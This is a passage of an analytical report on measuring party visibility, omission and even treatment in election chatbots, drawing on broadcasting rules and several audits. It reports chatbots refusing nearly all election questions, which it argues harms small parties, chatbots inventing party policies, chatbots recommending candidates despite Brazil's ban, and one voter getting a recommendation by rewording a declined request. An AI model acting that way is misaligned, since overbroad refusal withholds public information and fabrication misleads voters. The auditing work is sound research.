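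A published rule also lets parties check their allocation and contest it. D'Avila could have calculated whether his 22 seconds were correct. In Britain, the Liberal Democrats asked for "clear, objective criteria" so that a party would know in advance what coverage it would get for given results. Ofcom refused, saying that setting specific levels would be neither appropriate nor straightforward. A British party that objects to its coverage therefore has to argue that a broadcaster's judgement was wrong, which is much harder than showing that it received too few seconds.

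But British parties can complain to Ofcom's Election Committee, which can hear a serious complaint within days and order a broadcaster to correct the problem before polling day. The Liberal Democrats called the process flawed because it begins only after the broadcast. A party with a complaint about a chatbot has no comparable body, and it can't see the answers other people received. Publishing m would be a start, but the reply that parties can contest a rule is convincing only if someone other than the developer can decide the complaint.

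### A dispute over debate places

Brazil's Supreme Court decided a case of this kind in August 2016. The election law guarantees places in broadcast debates to candidates of parties above a certain size in Congress (now at least five members) and lets broadcasters invite others. Under the same law, the rules of a first-round debate, including the number of participants, count as approved once two-thirds of the eligible candidates agree. Candidates with guaranteed places could therefore have voted to keep out a smaller rival the broadcaster wanted to invite.

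TRE-CE's notes record that on 25 August a majority of the court held that the other candidates could not exclude a candidate whom the broadcaster had chosen to invite. Six days later the court added that broadcasters don't need the other candidates' consent, but do need objective criteria that respect impartiality, equal treatment and the public's right to information. The second ruling was close, with five justices voting to reject the challenge altogether.

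The size requirement thus guarantees a place to parties that meet it without excluding those that don't. The same design would suit a chatbot. Every party above a published cutoff would always get space, and the developer could add others on stated grounds, such as a surge in the polls. Large parties would have no say in who else appears.

### No graded rule for chatbots yet

As of early December 2026, no AI developer or regulator appears to have adopted graded coverage for chatbots. Brazil's electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, has instead restricted what chatbots can tell voters. Its March resolution, *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), prohibits AI providers from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates or parties, even if the user asks. It also prohibits direct or indirect favouritism in automated replies.

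The resolution doesn't specify how much space each party should get, and a strict reading might even rule out graded coverage. Giving the largest party the most words arguably prioritises it, although Brazilian law gives that party the most free airtime. Mentioning parties equally and in random order is probably the safest way to comply. Many chatbots did not comply in the first weeks. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), an AFP report from April, found them still answering when asked who the best candidate was. The Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro's *Boca de IA* (2026) tested chatbots in March, before the ban took effect, and again in May.

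The other three countries' rules were not written for chatbots. Ofcom's code covers broadcasters and the BBC's on-demand services, and India's scheme covers state-owned media. Germany's Parties Act binds public authorities, so it might apply to a chatbot that a ministry or city runs for voters, but not to ChatGPT or Claude.

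## Counting how often each party is named

Checking whether a chatbot follows one of these rules requires counting how often it names each party and comparing the result with a baseline, the distribution of attention that the rule calls for. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) did this for the June 2024 European Parliament election in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*. Their study was an audit, in which they put planned questions to deployed systems and analysed the answers from outside.

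The audit covered four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo) and two chatbots (ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot) in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. Automated browsers that typed and scrolled like human users collected 1,455 first pages of search results through home internet connections in each country. The two chatbots together gave only 128 answers.

### Writing the questions

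A visibility count needs open questions, which let the chatbot choose which parties to name. Damião and colleagues asked the chatbots what the European Parliament parties are, which European party is best, who is going to win, and whom to vote for. The first question has a complete and correct answer. The third draws attention to parties that are rising in the polls, as the radical right was in 2024. The other two ask for a recommendation, so a chatbot may name a single party or refuse. Because the questions invite such different answers, the results for each are worth reporting separately.

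Two counts from the UK's May 2026 elections show how much the choice of questions affects the result. According to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), the analytics firm Peec put 5,000 prompts on UK political issues to popular chatbots and found that Nigel Farage of Reform UK was by far the most-mentioned leader. *How are AI chatbots helping voters choose who to vote for* (Barron, 2026) describes a count by the communications firm MHP Group, based on 100 questions about local election issues such as roads, bins and crime. Labour appeared in 21% of answers, the Greens in 15% and Reform in 14%. The results are compatible because the first count ranks leaders and the second ranks parties, but a newspaper could use either to say which party chatbots favour.

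### Repeating them across places, languages and days

A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so an auditor has to repeat each question. Asking it in other places, in other languages or on other dates shows whether the pattern holds more widely.

The language of a query makes a large difference to search results. When Damião and colleagues searched Google in English from different countries, the sites returned in any two countries had an average overlap of 0.58, on a scale from 0 (no sites in common) to 1 (identical). With queries in the local languages, the average was 0.11. The chatbot tests used language as a proxy for location, so the questions for Germany and Austria were identical, and nothing in the wording indicated which country's parties the user could vote for.

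Counts go out of date because companies keep changing their chatbots. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) describes a study that asked six AI assistants 61 questions, once in each of four languages, and collected 1,464 answers. The share of answers in which ChatGPT recommended a party fell from 43% in January to 14% by November, so a count from January would have misdescribed the chatbot that voters used before the election. By contrast, Fortune (2025) reports that MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 US campaign and collected more than 16 million answers.

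Most audits use new accounts with no history, which keeps the answers comparable but differs from how people use chatbots. The Algorithms+Elections Project dealt with this by using participants' own accounts. Geiß, who studied Norway's 2025 election campaign, found that chatbots significantly changed which parties they emphasised when a question mentioned the user's occupation or ideology. An auditor can add such details, but should count those answers separately from answers to the open questions.

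### Turning names into parties

The next step is to find every party and politician in the answers. Damião and colleagues had GPT-4o do this and then checked all the distinct results by hand. Simple text matching would be cheaper, but party names often have other meanings. Tisza, the main challenger to Hungary's governing party before the 2026 election, shares its name with a river, and the name of the Spanish party Sumar means "to add up". Such errors would affect findings like one from the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, which reported that chatbots rarely mentioned Tisza and gave other parties disproportionate emphasis.

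A count of party mentions must either assign politicians to parties or leave them out. The European audit, for example, counted the politician Hildegard Bentele as a mention of the CDU. This is reasonable, but it favours parties with famous leaders and parties in government, since an answer may name a chancellor only as the head of the government. Counting leaders separately would show how much of a party's visibility comes from one person, though this was difficult for BSW while its full name included Sahra Wagenknecht's.

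Parties also change their names. Sumar is now called Broad Front, so a count that searches for only one name will miss some mentions. An auditor needs a dated list of every name, abbreviation and nickname.

To compare five countries, Damião and colleagues sorted parties into five families: radical left, mainstream left, Greens, mainstream right and radical right. Several of their decisions could have moved the totals:

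- They counted only parties that already had seats in the 2019–2024 parliament. Read literally, this leaves out BSW, which was a few months old.
- Ireland's Fianna Fáil, then a governing party, has no family in their classification.
- Poland's Law and Justice, one of the country's two largest parties, is in the radical right, although the expert survey they used labels it conservative.
- They list GL/PvdA, a joint ticket of the Dutch Greens and the Dutch Labour Party, under the Greens.

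The last decision counts each mention of a coalition as a full mention of the Greens. An auditor could instead split the mention between the partners or treat the coalition as a single party, as long as the baseline uses the same rule.

### What counts as one mention

If an answer names a party five times, an auditor can count five mentions or one. Counting all five gives a party a higher total when its name is repeated, though the answer might repeat the name only because it is criticising the party. If the auditor counts one, a party mentioned in passing gets the same total as a party discussed for a long paragraph.

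The European audit counted mentions differently for search results and chatbots. A search headline that named the AfD, one of its politicians and its European group counted as one mention of the radical right, while each distinct name in a chatbot's answer counted separately. The 2019–2024 parliament had seven political groups, of which the audit placed two in the radical right, two in the mainstream right and one in each of the three other families. A chatbot that correctly listed all seven groups once would therefore give the radical right two-sevenths of the mentions, or 28.6%. That is 8.6 points above an equal share for each of the five families and about 12.6 points above the radical right's 2019 share of seats. ChatGPT's actual figures were 13.3 and 17.3 points, so much of its apparent lean could come from listing the groups.

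The auditor also has to choose what to divide by. In the Spanish study, 149 answers contained 280 recommendations, and the Socialists received 23.6% of them, or about 66. If no answer counted the same party twice, the Socialists appeared in 44% of the answers that recommended anyone. Both percentages are correct, but only the 23.6% can be compared with a baseline that adds up to 100%.

### What the European audit found

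After these steps, the visibility of a party or party family is its share of all mentions. Damião and colleagues compared these shares with polls and the 2019 results, both measured in seats, and with news coverage.

Google mentioned the radical right far more than any of these baselines would predict. In the paper's main text, the excess is 30 percentage points over polls, 32 over past results and 17 over news coverage. The more detailed figures in the appendix match these except for polls, where the excess is 24.5 points. The table uses the appendix figures, in percentage points, and adds equal shares as a fourth baseline.

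| System and family | Against equal shares | Against news coverage | Against polls | Against 2019 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, radical right | +27.8 | +16.8 | +24.5 | +31.8 |
| ChatGPT, radical right | +13.3 | +2.3 | +10.0 | +17.3 |
| Copilot, radical right | +3.1 | −7.9 | −0.3 | +7.0 |
| Google, Greens | −13.9 | −2.6 | −2.0 | −5.9 |
| ChatGPT, Greens | −0.9 | +10.4 | +11.0 | +7.1 |
| Copilot, Greens | +6.2 | +17.4 | +18.1 | +14.1 |

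Whether a chatbot mentions a party too often depends on the baseline. ChatGPT over-represented the radical right compared with polls and past results, but hardly at all compared with news coverage. Copilot mentioned the radical right too often, too rarely or almost exactly the right amount, depending on the baseline. ChatGPT mentioned the Greens more than news coverage, polls or past results would predict, but slightly less than an equal share.

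The news baseline is itself skewed. *Cross-National Evidence of Disproportionate Media Visibility for the Radical Right* (2026), which analysed about 21,500 news items from the same five countries, found that the radical right got more coverage than its actual or projected results justified, especially in Austria, Germany and Ireland. The imbalance grew in the final weeks of the campaign. Damião and colleagues averaged news over two months but ran their searches in the last week, so part of Google's 17-point excess over the media may be due to the timing of the searches.

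The statistical evidence is also weaker for the chatbots than for some of the search engines. Ten results for one query are not independent of each other, so Damião and colleagues repeated their tests with each query as a single observation. ChatGPT then no longer differed significantly from news coverage, polls or past election results, and Google no longer did for the radical right. DuckDuckGo and Yahoo still named the radical right significantly more often than all three baselines. With so few chatbot questions, the stricter test could easily have missed a real bias, so the lack of significance doesn't show that ChatGPT was balanced.

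The audit didn't measure tone, so a headline about an AfD scandal counts the same as one about an AfD victory. Damião and colleagues do cite research finding that visibility affects votes whatever the tone. They also found that in the United States, Google named the two parties about equally often, yet 83% of its results on issues concerned topics that matter more to Republican voters, mostly the economy. A count of party names would miss this agenda bias.

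The models are also old, and companies have since replaced them several times. The main text lists GPT-4o, but an appendix table lists GPT-3.5 and dates some of the answers to June 2025, a year after the election.

Geiß's more recent Norwegian study found a broadly similar result for small parties. When asked conventional questions, chatbots gave all the major parties roughly similar attention, whereas news media concentrated on the large ones. Supporters of equal mention would prefer the chatbots' answers, while supporters of proportional coverage might prefer the news.

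### One number for the whole gap

A difference index summarises how far a set of answers is from a baseline:

D = ½ (|v₁ − b₁| + |v₂ − b₂| + … + |vₖ − bₖ|)

Here vᵢ is party i's observed share of mentions and bᵢ is its share under the baseline. Halving the sum avoids counting each misplaced mention twice, for the party that gained it and the party that lost it. D is the share of mentions that would have to move to another party to match the baseline. It is 0 for a perfect match and 100% if the two distributions have no party in common. Political scientists use the same formula, called the Loosemore–Hanby index, to compare parties' vote shares with their seat shares.

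Suppose an auditor collects 100 answers about the German election and counts each party at most once per answer, for a total of 500 mentions. These figures are invented:

| | CDU/CSU | AfD | SPD | Greens | Die Linke | BSW | FDP | SSW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming the party | 95 | 90 | 95 | 85 | 65 | 25 | 45 | 0 |
| Share of mentions | 19% | 18% | 19% | 17% | 13% | 5% | 9% | 0% |

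With votes as the baseline, the differences are 10.8, 3.8, 1.8, 4.9, 3.8, 0.2, 4.5 and 0.2 points. They add up to 30, so D is 15. The next table repeats the calculation, in percentage points, for each of the seven rules compared earlier.

| Baseline | Difference index | Party with the largest shortfall | BSW's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 23.5 | SSW (−12.5) | −7.5 |
| By votes | 15.0 | CDU/CSU (−10.8) | −0.2 |
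| By seats | 20.3 | CDU/CSU (−14.0) | +5.0 |
| Mixed, m = 0.1 | 14.3 | CDU/CSU (−9.1) | −0.9 |
| Mixed, m = 0.45 | 12.2 | SSW (−5.7) | −3.5 |
| German floor | 11.5 | CDU/CSU (−8.5) | +0.2 |
| Three tiers | 8.3 | SSW (−6.3) | −1.3 |

The same answers deviate almost three times as much from equal mention as from the tier system. BSW's 25 mentions are far too few under equal mention, about right by votes and too many by seats. A developer choosing the baseline after seeing the results would probably choose the tiers, so the baseline should be public before the count begins.

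Part of the gap comes from the method of counting. Each party counts at most once per answer, and the answers name five parties on average, so no party's share can exceed 20%. The CDU/CSU's baseline by votes is 29.8% and the AfD's is 21.8%, so even the best possible set of such answers would have an index of 11.6. Counting words removes this limit and is the better measure for any rule that gives large parties more space.

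The index also doesn't show which parties gain and lose. Under the vote baseline, never naming the SSW adds only 0.1 points to D. Applied to the European audit, the index is 22 for ChatGPT and 17 for Copilot against equal shares, but 13 and 21 against news coverage. Copilot therefore looks more balanced than ChatGPT against equal shares but less balanced against news coverage. Against polls they score 21 and 20, although ChatGPT over-represented the radical right by ten points and Copilot didn't over-represent it at all. Auditors should publish the gap for each party alongside the index.

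Small samples push the index up, because chance alone produces some differences and the formula ignores their direction. The percentages published for Copilot are consistent with a total of just 65 mentions. If a chatbot were equally likely to mention each of five families, 65 independent mentions would still produce an average index of about 10, so chance could account for more than half of Copilot's index of 17.

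### How many mentions a small party needs

Suppose a party's baseline is 5% of mentions and the auditor wants to know whether a chatbot gives it only 3%. Two percentage points sounds like a small gap, but the party would be losing two-fifths of its visibility. The number of independent mentions needed is approximately:

n = (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the baseline share, 0.05, and p₁ is the true share, 0.03. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a chatbot that follows the baseline would fail the test one time in 20. The value 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. The auditor needs about 800 mentions. Comparing two chatbots, one at 5% and the other at 3%, takes about 1,500 mentions from each.

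The European audit fell far short of this. ChatGPT's published percentages are consistent with a total of 162 mentions, of which a party with a 5% share would get about eight. With this much data, Damião and colleagues could reasonably test five broad party families, but not individual small parties.

The number of mentions an auditor needs also depends on the rule. Under equal mention among eight parties, the SSW should get an eighth of all mentions. If it is missing from 23 independent mentions in a row, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the chatbot is breaking the rule. Under proportional coverage by votes, the auditor would need around 1,900 mentions in a row without the SSW to be equally confident, because the party's vote share is so small that long gaps are normal.

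These calculations assume that each mention is independent, which is rarely true. An answer that has named the CDU/CSU will usually go on to name the SPD, and a chatbot tends to give much the same list each time someone repeats a question. Survey researchers correct for such clustering by multiplying the sample size by:

1 + (c − 1)r

Here c is the number of mentions per cluster, with each question treated as a cluster, and r is the correlation between mentions in the same cluster. If an auditor asks every question 20 times and each answer names five parties, c is 100. If r is only 0.05, the multiplier is 5.95, which raises the required sample from 800 mentions to about 4,800, or 960 answers to 48 questions.

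Asking each question only four times reduces c to 20 and the multiplier to 1.95. The auditor then needs about 1,560 mentions, or 78 questions and 312 answers, for the same precision. Writing 30 more questions saves nearly 650 answers and makes the result less dependent on the wording of any one question.

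## Leaving parties out

A count of mentions covers many answers, but each user usually sees only one. A party can therefore get its proper share of mentions overall and still be missing from most of the answers that should have included it.

A chatbot can leave a party out in three ways. It may omit the party's name when a user asks which parties are standing. It may skip the party's position when a user asks what the parties say about rent. It may also refuse to answer, which leaves out every party.

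A search for party names will not catch every missing position. An answer on rent that ends with "the FDP and BSW are also standing" mentions both parties but not their housing policies.

### The omission rate

A party's omission rate is the share of answers that should have named it and didn't:

oᵢ = 1 − nᵢ / Nᵢ

Nᵢ is the number of answers that should name party i under the neutrality rule, and nᵢ is the number of those answers that do name it. For issue questions, an auditor can also require the answer to give the party's position. The calculation excludes answers in which the party doesn't belong. For example, an answer to "Which parties want to cap rents?" doesn't count toward Nᵢ for a party that opposes a cap.

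Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot what the German parties say about ten topics and collects ten answers on each, all 300 words long. The developer's rule is that every answer should cover the seven main parties. One topic is arms deliveries to Ukraine, which BSW campaigned against. The chatbot gives BSW half of each answer on that topic and never mentions it on the other nine, while the FDP gets 13 words every time. These figures are invented:

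| Party | Words per answer on Ukraine | Words per answer on the other topics | Share of all words | Share of votes, 2025 | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSW | 150 | 0 | 5.0% | 4.98% | 90% |
| FDP | 13 | 13 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 0% |

Both parties' visibility almost exactly matches proportional coverage, so neither would noticeably raise the difference index. But someone who asks about rent, pensions or schools will never learn that BSW has a policy on them.

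Large omission rates are also easier to detect than small gaps in visibility, which can take hundreds of mentions to establish. If ten independent answers on rent all leave BSW out, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true omission rate on that topic is above 74% (0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74).

A developer could reduce every omission rate to zero by listing all 28 German parties in every answer. In Saxony-Anhalt, where 12 lists were on the ballot, the user couldn't vote for 16 of those 28 parties. Auditors should also report the share of named parties that were not on the ballot, here 57%.

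### When an omission is bias

A missing party is not enough to show bias, because every short answer leaves something out. A better test is whether a stated rule would have included the party. If the rule covers parties on the user's ballot, an answer must include the SSW for a voter in Kiel but can leave it out for a voter in Munich.

Without a stated rule, it is often impossible to tell whether leaving a party out was neutral. For example, an answer might name the FDP but not BSW. No rule based on votes or seats in the 2025 federal election would produce this answer, because BSW won more votes than the FDP and neither won a seat. A rule based on Infratest's December 2026 poll might, because the institute reported a figure for the FDP but counted BSW under "others". A rule based on the 2021 election might too, because BSW did not exist then. The developer could defend the answer afterwards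 by choosing a rule that fits it.

A rule can also allow some omissions. If software picks three of seven parties at random for each answer, each party should be missing from about 57% of answers. An omission rate of 80% over many answers would be evidence of bias, but a rate of 57% would not. Comparisons between parties should therefore use each party's omission rate minus the rate expected under the rule.

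One objection is that a developer can write a rule that suits it. "Name the parties in parliament" is clear and public, but it leaves out both BSW and the FDP. A rule is more credible if the developer publishes it before the campaign, words it so that it could apply to any party and also uses it in other countries. The answer should also tell the user how the parties were selected and that the list is incomplete. One short sentence is enough, such as "These are the parties with seats in the Bundestag, and others are also standing."

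Reserving the word "bias" for deliberate favouritism, as some people would, seems too narrow here, because a BSW supporter loses just as much if the cause is missing data. An omission counts as bias if it keeps happening to the same party when the rule requires including that party.

### Excluding a party on purpose

The stated-rule test is hardest to apply when the rule itself excludes a party for its views. Broadcasters in French-speaking Belgium have had such a rule, the *cordon sanitaire médiatique*, since the early 1990s. They adopted it after the far-right Vlaams Blok made large gains in Flanders at the 1991 election. RTBF, the public broadcaster, and the main private channels don't let far-right politicians take part in live debates or interviews. Journalists still report on far-right parties and can use recorded statements, which they edit and put in context.

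The practice has a legal basis. In 1999 Belgium's highest administrative court, the Council of State, rejected a challenge by the Front National, a small French-speaking party that RTBF had excluded from its election programmes. The regional media regulator later added similar limits to its election rules.

Its defenders argue that live television gives a journalist no time to check a claim before the audience hears it, and that a place in a debate makes racism look like an ordinary policy option. They also argue that a democracy has no duty to give airtime to people who would take rights away from others. As evidence that the policy works, they point out that Wallonia, the French-speaking south, has no sizeable far-right party, while Vlaams Belang, the successor to Vlaams Blok, won 20 of the 150 seats in the federal parliament in 2024.

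The results are hard to attribute to the broadcasters. The political scientist Léonie de Jonge, who has compared the two regions, gives the media some of the credit, but also cites the poor organisation of the French-speaking far right and how the other parties behaved. Flanders has a long-standing nationalist movement and Wallonia has nothing similar, so the two regions would probably have differed anyway.

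Critics object that editors, rather than courts, decide which lawful parties count as far right. Exclusion can help a party present itself as a victim, and it is less effective now that politicians can reach voters through social media. The practice can also spread beyond its original purpose. In January 2025 RTBF showed Donald Trump's inauguration speech with a delay of about two minutes so that journalists could analyse it first. Georges-Louis Bouchez, the leader of the French-speaking liberals, was among those who objected.

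Most of the case for Belgium's media cordon depends on the broadcast being live, which a chatbot's answer is not. The model can report a party's claim and correct it in the same paragraph, roughly as RTBF does with recorded statements. The Belgian practice might justify a chatbot's refusal to play a far-right politician or write a far-right party's leaflets. It gives little support for leaving the party off a list of those standing for election, since RTBF's journalists report how many seats Vlaams Belang won.

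Leaving out a party also makes an answer less accurate, especially if the party is large. A description of an election barely changes without a party that won 1% of the vote. But Germany's AfD won 20.8% in 2025 and led the polls in December 2026, so a user given an answer without it would misunderstand every coalition under discussion. In extreme cases, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party that seeks to abolish the democratic order. A banned party is not on the ballot, so an ordinary eligibility rule would exclude it without any judgement by the developer.

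A developer that excludes a lawful party should, at a minimum, say so in the answer. Otherwise a user can't tell an excluded party from one that isn't standing. The Belgian rule is at least public, and the Front National could challenge it in court.

### Local parties before the Dutch municipal elections

In Dutch municipal elections, many voters choose parties that exist in only one town. Together these parties won roughly a third of the vote in 2022. On 12 March 2026, six days before the next municipal elections, the Dutch data protection authority warned that chatbots leave out these local parties, as NL Times' *voting aid* reported. The authority, which also coordinates Dutch supervision of AI, had tested chatbots before the October 2025 parliamentary election and found that they put one of the same two national parties first in over 56% of cases, according to Security Management.

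The March test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the encrypted email company Beeble, reports that less than 1% of the voting recommendations named a specific local party. If recommendations had followed the 2022 vote, about one in three would have. The 1% figure is second-hand, but it is so low that even a large error would still leave local parties underrepresented. The post also reports that some chatbots invented party policies or attributed to a party the opposite of what its manifesto proposed.

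The figure is not an omission rate for any particular party, because a recommendation usually names only one or a few parties. Even a perfect chatbot would leave most local parties out of most recommendations. To calculate omission rates, an auditor would have to ask the chatbot which parties are standing in each municipality and compare its answers with the official lists. The two measures also call for different remedies, since a chatbot that never lists a local party probably doesn't know about it, while one that lists the party but never recommends it may be matching voters to parties badly.

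Dutch voters had the opposite problem with keus.nl, an AI voting aid that ran on Claude. In February 2026 local media reported that the site gave misleading advice for Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen, and the regional broadcaster RTV Utrecht ran a headline that a voting aid had recommended parties that weren't taking part. Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), a note from officials to the Dutch interior minister, mentions another complaint, that such aids asked voters about subjects outside a municipal council's control.

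Mirjam Bikker, a member of parliament for the Christian party ChristenUnie, asked the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, 13 questions about the reports. He replied on 13 March, five days before the vote, in *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026). Heerma shared Bikker's concern and wrote that even very strict instructions don't make the answers of AI voting aids reliable. But no Dutch authority had the power to act against unreliable or opaque ones, and the government had always stayed out of voting aids to remain neutral. Heerma advised parties that found mistakes to contact the provider. He did not know how many people had used the sites.

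By then the maker of keus.nl had taken it offline, saying it had been an interesting experiment but still had too many flaws. In July, Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026) told parliament that voters had made more use of AI voting aids before the elections and that Heerma was still examining what role the government should have.

A model may name absent parties and omit local ones for the same reason. Not every national party stands in every municipality, so a model that answers a question about Gouda with the parties it knows from national politics will include some that aren't on the ballot there and leave out local ones that are. Heerma is probably right that instructions alone won't prevent this. Ordinary software could prevent it by checking each name against the official list of candidates before the user sees the answer.

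### Why small parties go missing

The most common explanation for leaving out small parties is that too little text exists about them. Beeble attributes the Dutch result to this, and it is plausible for a party that stands in one town and appears mainly in its local newspaper. Evidence from national elections is more mixed. In Norway, chatbots gave the major parties roughly similar attention whatever their size. In Japan, they recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning voters, though it is far from the largest party. It does have a free online newspaper, so the amount of text a model can access may matter more than a party's vote share.

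**New parties.** A model's training data can't cover a party that appeared after the data ended. BSW became a party in January 2024, after GPT-4o's original training data ended in October 2023. In September 2024, BSW won 15.8% in the state election in Thuringia and 11.8% in Saxony. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based research and advocacy group, tested several models on those elections, including GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5. Without a web search, neither of those two could have had much information about BSW.

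A party's change of name causes a similar problem. The Dutch minister's letter of July 2026 uses the name PRO for the party of two members of parliament who were elected for GroenLinks-PvdA. A model with older training data might still give voters the old name at the provincial elections in March 2027.

Web search should solve both problems, but only if the chatbot searches and can open the right pages. Hartholt (2026) reports in *Gemeenten blokkeren ChatGPT zonder dat zelf te weten* that AI-Checker.nl examined the websites of all 342 Dutch municipalities and found that dozens were blocking assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity. Most blocks came from the website suppliers' security settings, and the municipalities didn't know about them. A municipality's website is an obvious place to look for the local list of candidates, so a block could easily lead to an incomplete answer.

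However, AI-Checker.nl looked at access to websites, not at what chatbots told voters. Dozens of municipalities out of 342 are too few to explain why recommendations across the country almost never named a local party. Even where the site is open, a chatbot may not search it or may not know which municipality the user lives in.

The evidence that smaller languages make omissions worse is the weakest. Models have less text to learn from in Greek or Romanian than in English, so one would expect them to know less about Greek and Romanian parties. But Democracy Reporting International's audit found no disadvantage for Serbian, although it measured the range of views in an answer and didn't count parties. Language can't be the main cause in the Dutch case, because the same chatbots had no trouble naming national parties in the same language.

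An auditor can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a chatbot leaves a local party out of its list. The auditor first turns off web search and asks about the party by name. If the chatbot describes it correctly, the model has the information and the omission is a selection problem. If the description is wrong, the auditor turns search back on, and if the party then appears in the list, the gap was in the training data. If the party is still missing, the auditor pastes the official list of candidates into the question. If the chatbot then names every party, the problem was retrieval. If it still omits the local party, the problem is selection, which more data won't fix. Asking the same questions in English would show how much the language of the question affects the answers.

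### Refusing to answer

The largest omissions occur when a chatbot won't discuss the election at all. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happened around the 2024 European and US elections. They counted cases of what they call active moderation, in which a separate layer on top of the model blocks the answer and shows a stock message such as "Looks like I can't respond to this topic". They distinguish this from fine-tuning, which changes how the model itself responds.

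The researchers typed 100 election queries in five languages into the web versions of Gemini and ChatGPT. They used software to send Copilot 100 questions in ten languages, twice each, for a total of 2,000 queries. Half of the questions were about the European election and half about the American one.

The three chatbots behaved very differently. Gemini answered only 2% of the election prompts. ChatGPT blocked few of them, although it sometimes replied that it had no data, which an auditor should count separately because the user gets no information but the company hasn't chosen to withhold it. Copilot's refusal rate depended mostly on the language:

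| Copilot test | Highest refusal rate | Lowest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the European election | English, 93% | Greek, 23% |
| Questions about the US election | English, 96% | German, 20% |

A voter who asked Copilot about the European election in English was about four times as likely to get a refusal as one who asked in Greek. The number of speakers doesn't explain the pattern, because Copilot blocked fewer questions in German than in Polish. Refusals also varied by election. When the researchers swapped only the election-related keywords in ten prompts, Copilot blocked 91% of the versions with American keywords but 71.8% of those with European ones. The gap was wider in Dutch, at 74% versus 39%.

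These rates also changed quickly. Three months later, Stanusch and colleagues repeated 50 of the European questions in four languages. Refusals had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and were roughly 30% in all four languages. Microsoft had made Copilot more consistent, mostly by making it refuse less often, and the researchers learned of the change only because they happened to test it again. AlgorithmWatch reports that its work made Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German substantially more reliable.

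Refusals can also depend on the interface. Copilot's page code suggested that Microsoft had added the blocking layer in May 2024, separately from the model. The same model could therefore answer an election question in a product without that layer. The audit doesn't report separate refusal rates for apps, websites and developer access, so it doesn't show how large this difference was.

Evidence from 2026 mostly concerns voting advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the voter in the Los Angeles case first sent Claude a photo of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. Claude declined, and advised her only after she reworded the request. ChatGPT also recommended parties much less often as the Spanish election approached. Neither example shows that the chatbots withheld information, because a chatbot can decline to pick a party and still list all the parties and their positions.

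### Whether silence is neutral

Stanusch and colleagues would rather have chatbots refuse consistently than answer badly. They found ChatGPT stating that voting in European elections was not compulsory in any member state, although it is compulsory in Belgium and a few others. Newer chatbots still make mistakes. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. Refusing every question would have prevented those errors, but also withheld the roughly 64% of answers in which the study found none.

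Refusal looks neutral because it treats every party alike, and omission rates seem to confirm this. If a chatbot refuses a share r of questions and omits party i from a share oᵢ of the answers it does give, the party's overall omission rate is:

r + (1 − r)oᵢ

Suppose a chatbot omits a large party from 5% of its answers and a small one from 60%. If it never refuses, the gap is 55 percentage points. If it refuses 98% of the time, as Gemini did in 2024, and refusals count as omissions, the rates are 98.1% and 99.2%. The gap is then only 1.1 points, even though the chatbot is just as unfair when it answers. An auditor should therefore report the refusal rate separately and calculate omission rates from the remaining answers.

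Refusing to name any party also hurts small parties more, because voters already know the large ones. If 98% of users had heard of the CDU/CSU and 60% had heard of BSW, a complete list of parties would introduce the CDU/CSU to 2 users in every 100 and BSW to 40. If the chatbot refused to give that list, BSW would lose 20 times as many chances to become known. These numbers are invented, but small parties lose more wherever they are less familiar.

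A defender of refusal can reply that the chatbot didn't create this difference in familiarity and has no duty to reduce it, and that users who get a refusal can still turn to newspapers and voting advice applications. This argument is reasonable if the refusal links to a complete source, such as the electoral authority's list or Wahl-O-Mat. Copilot's stock message instead suggested looking at Bing's search results, and the European audit found that search engines have their own imbalances.

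The case for refusing to answer also depends on the question. A chatbot can easily get a coalition forecast or a summary of a pension plan wrong, and a mistake could mislead a voter. But the list of parties on the ballot is a public record that ordinary software can copy exactly. Refusing to give that list prevents very few errors, and it most hurts parties the user hasn't heard of.

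## Treating the named parties alike

A chatbot can name every party and give each the right amount of space, yet describe some less accurately or more harshly than others. Checking for this requires judging the content of the answers, because visibility counts don't measure accuracy or harshness.

### A score for each party

To test for even treatment, an auditor chooses a quality that matters, such as stating a party's position correctly, and works out what share of the answers about each party have it. If qᵢ is party i's score, its deviation from the average of the other parties is:

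dᵢ = qᵢ − (sum of the other parties' scores) / (k − 1)

The spread is the gap between the best-served and worst-served parties:

spread = highest q − lowest q

Here are two invented chatbots, each tested on seven parties:

| | Parties A to F, each | Party G | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot 1 | 97% | 69% | 93% | 28 points |
| Chatbot 2 | 91% | 91% | 91% | 0 points |

Chatbot 1 has the higher average, but nearly a third of its answers about party G are wrong. G's deviation from the average of the other six parties is −28 points. Its deviation from the average of all seven would be only −24, because G's own score lowers that average. As with paired prompts, a problem with one party is harder to see in the overall average when the list of parties is longer.

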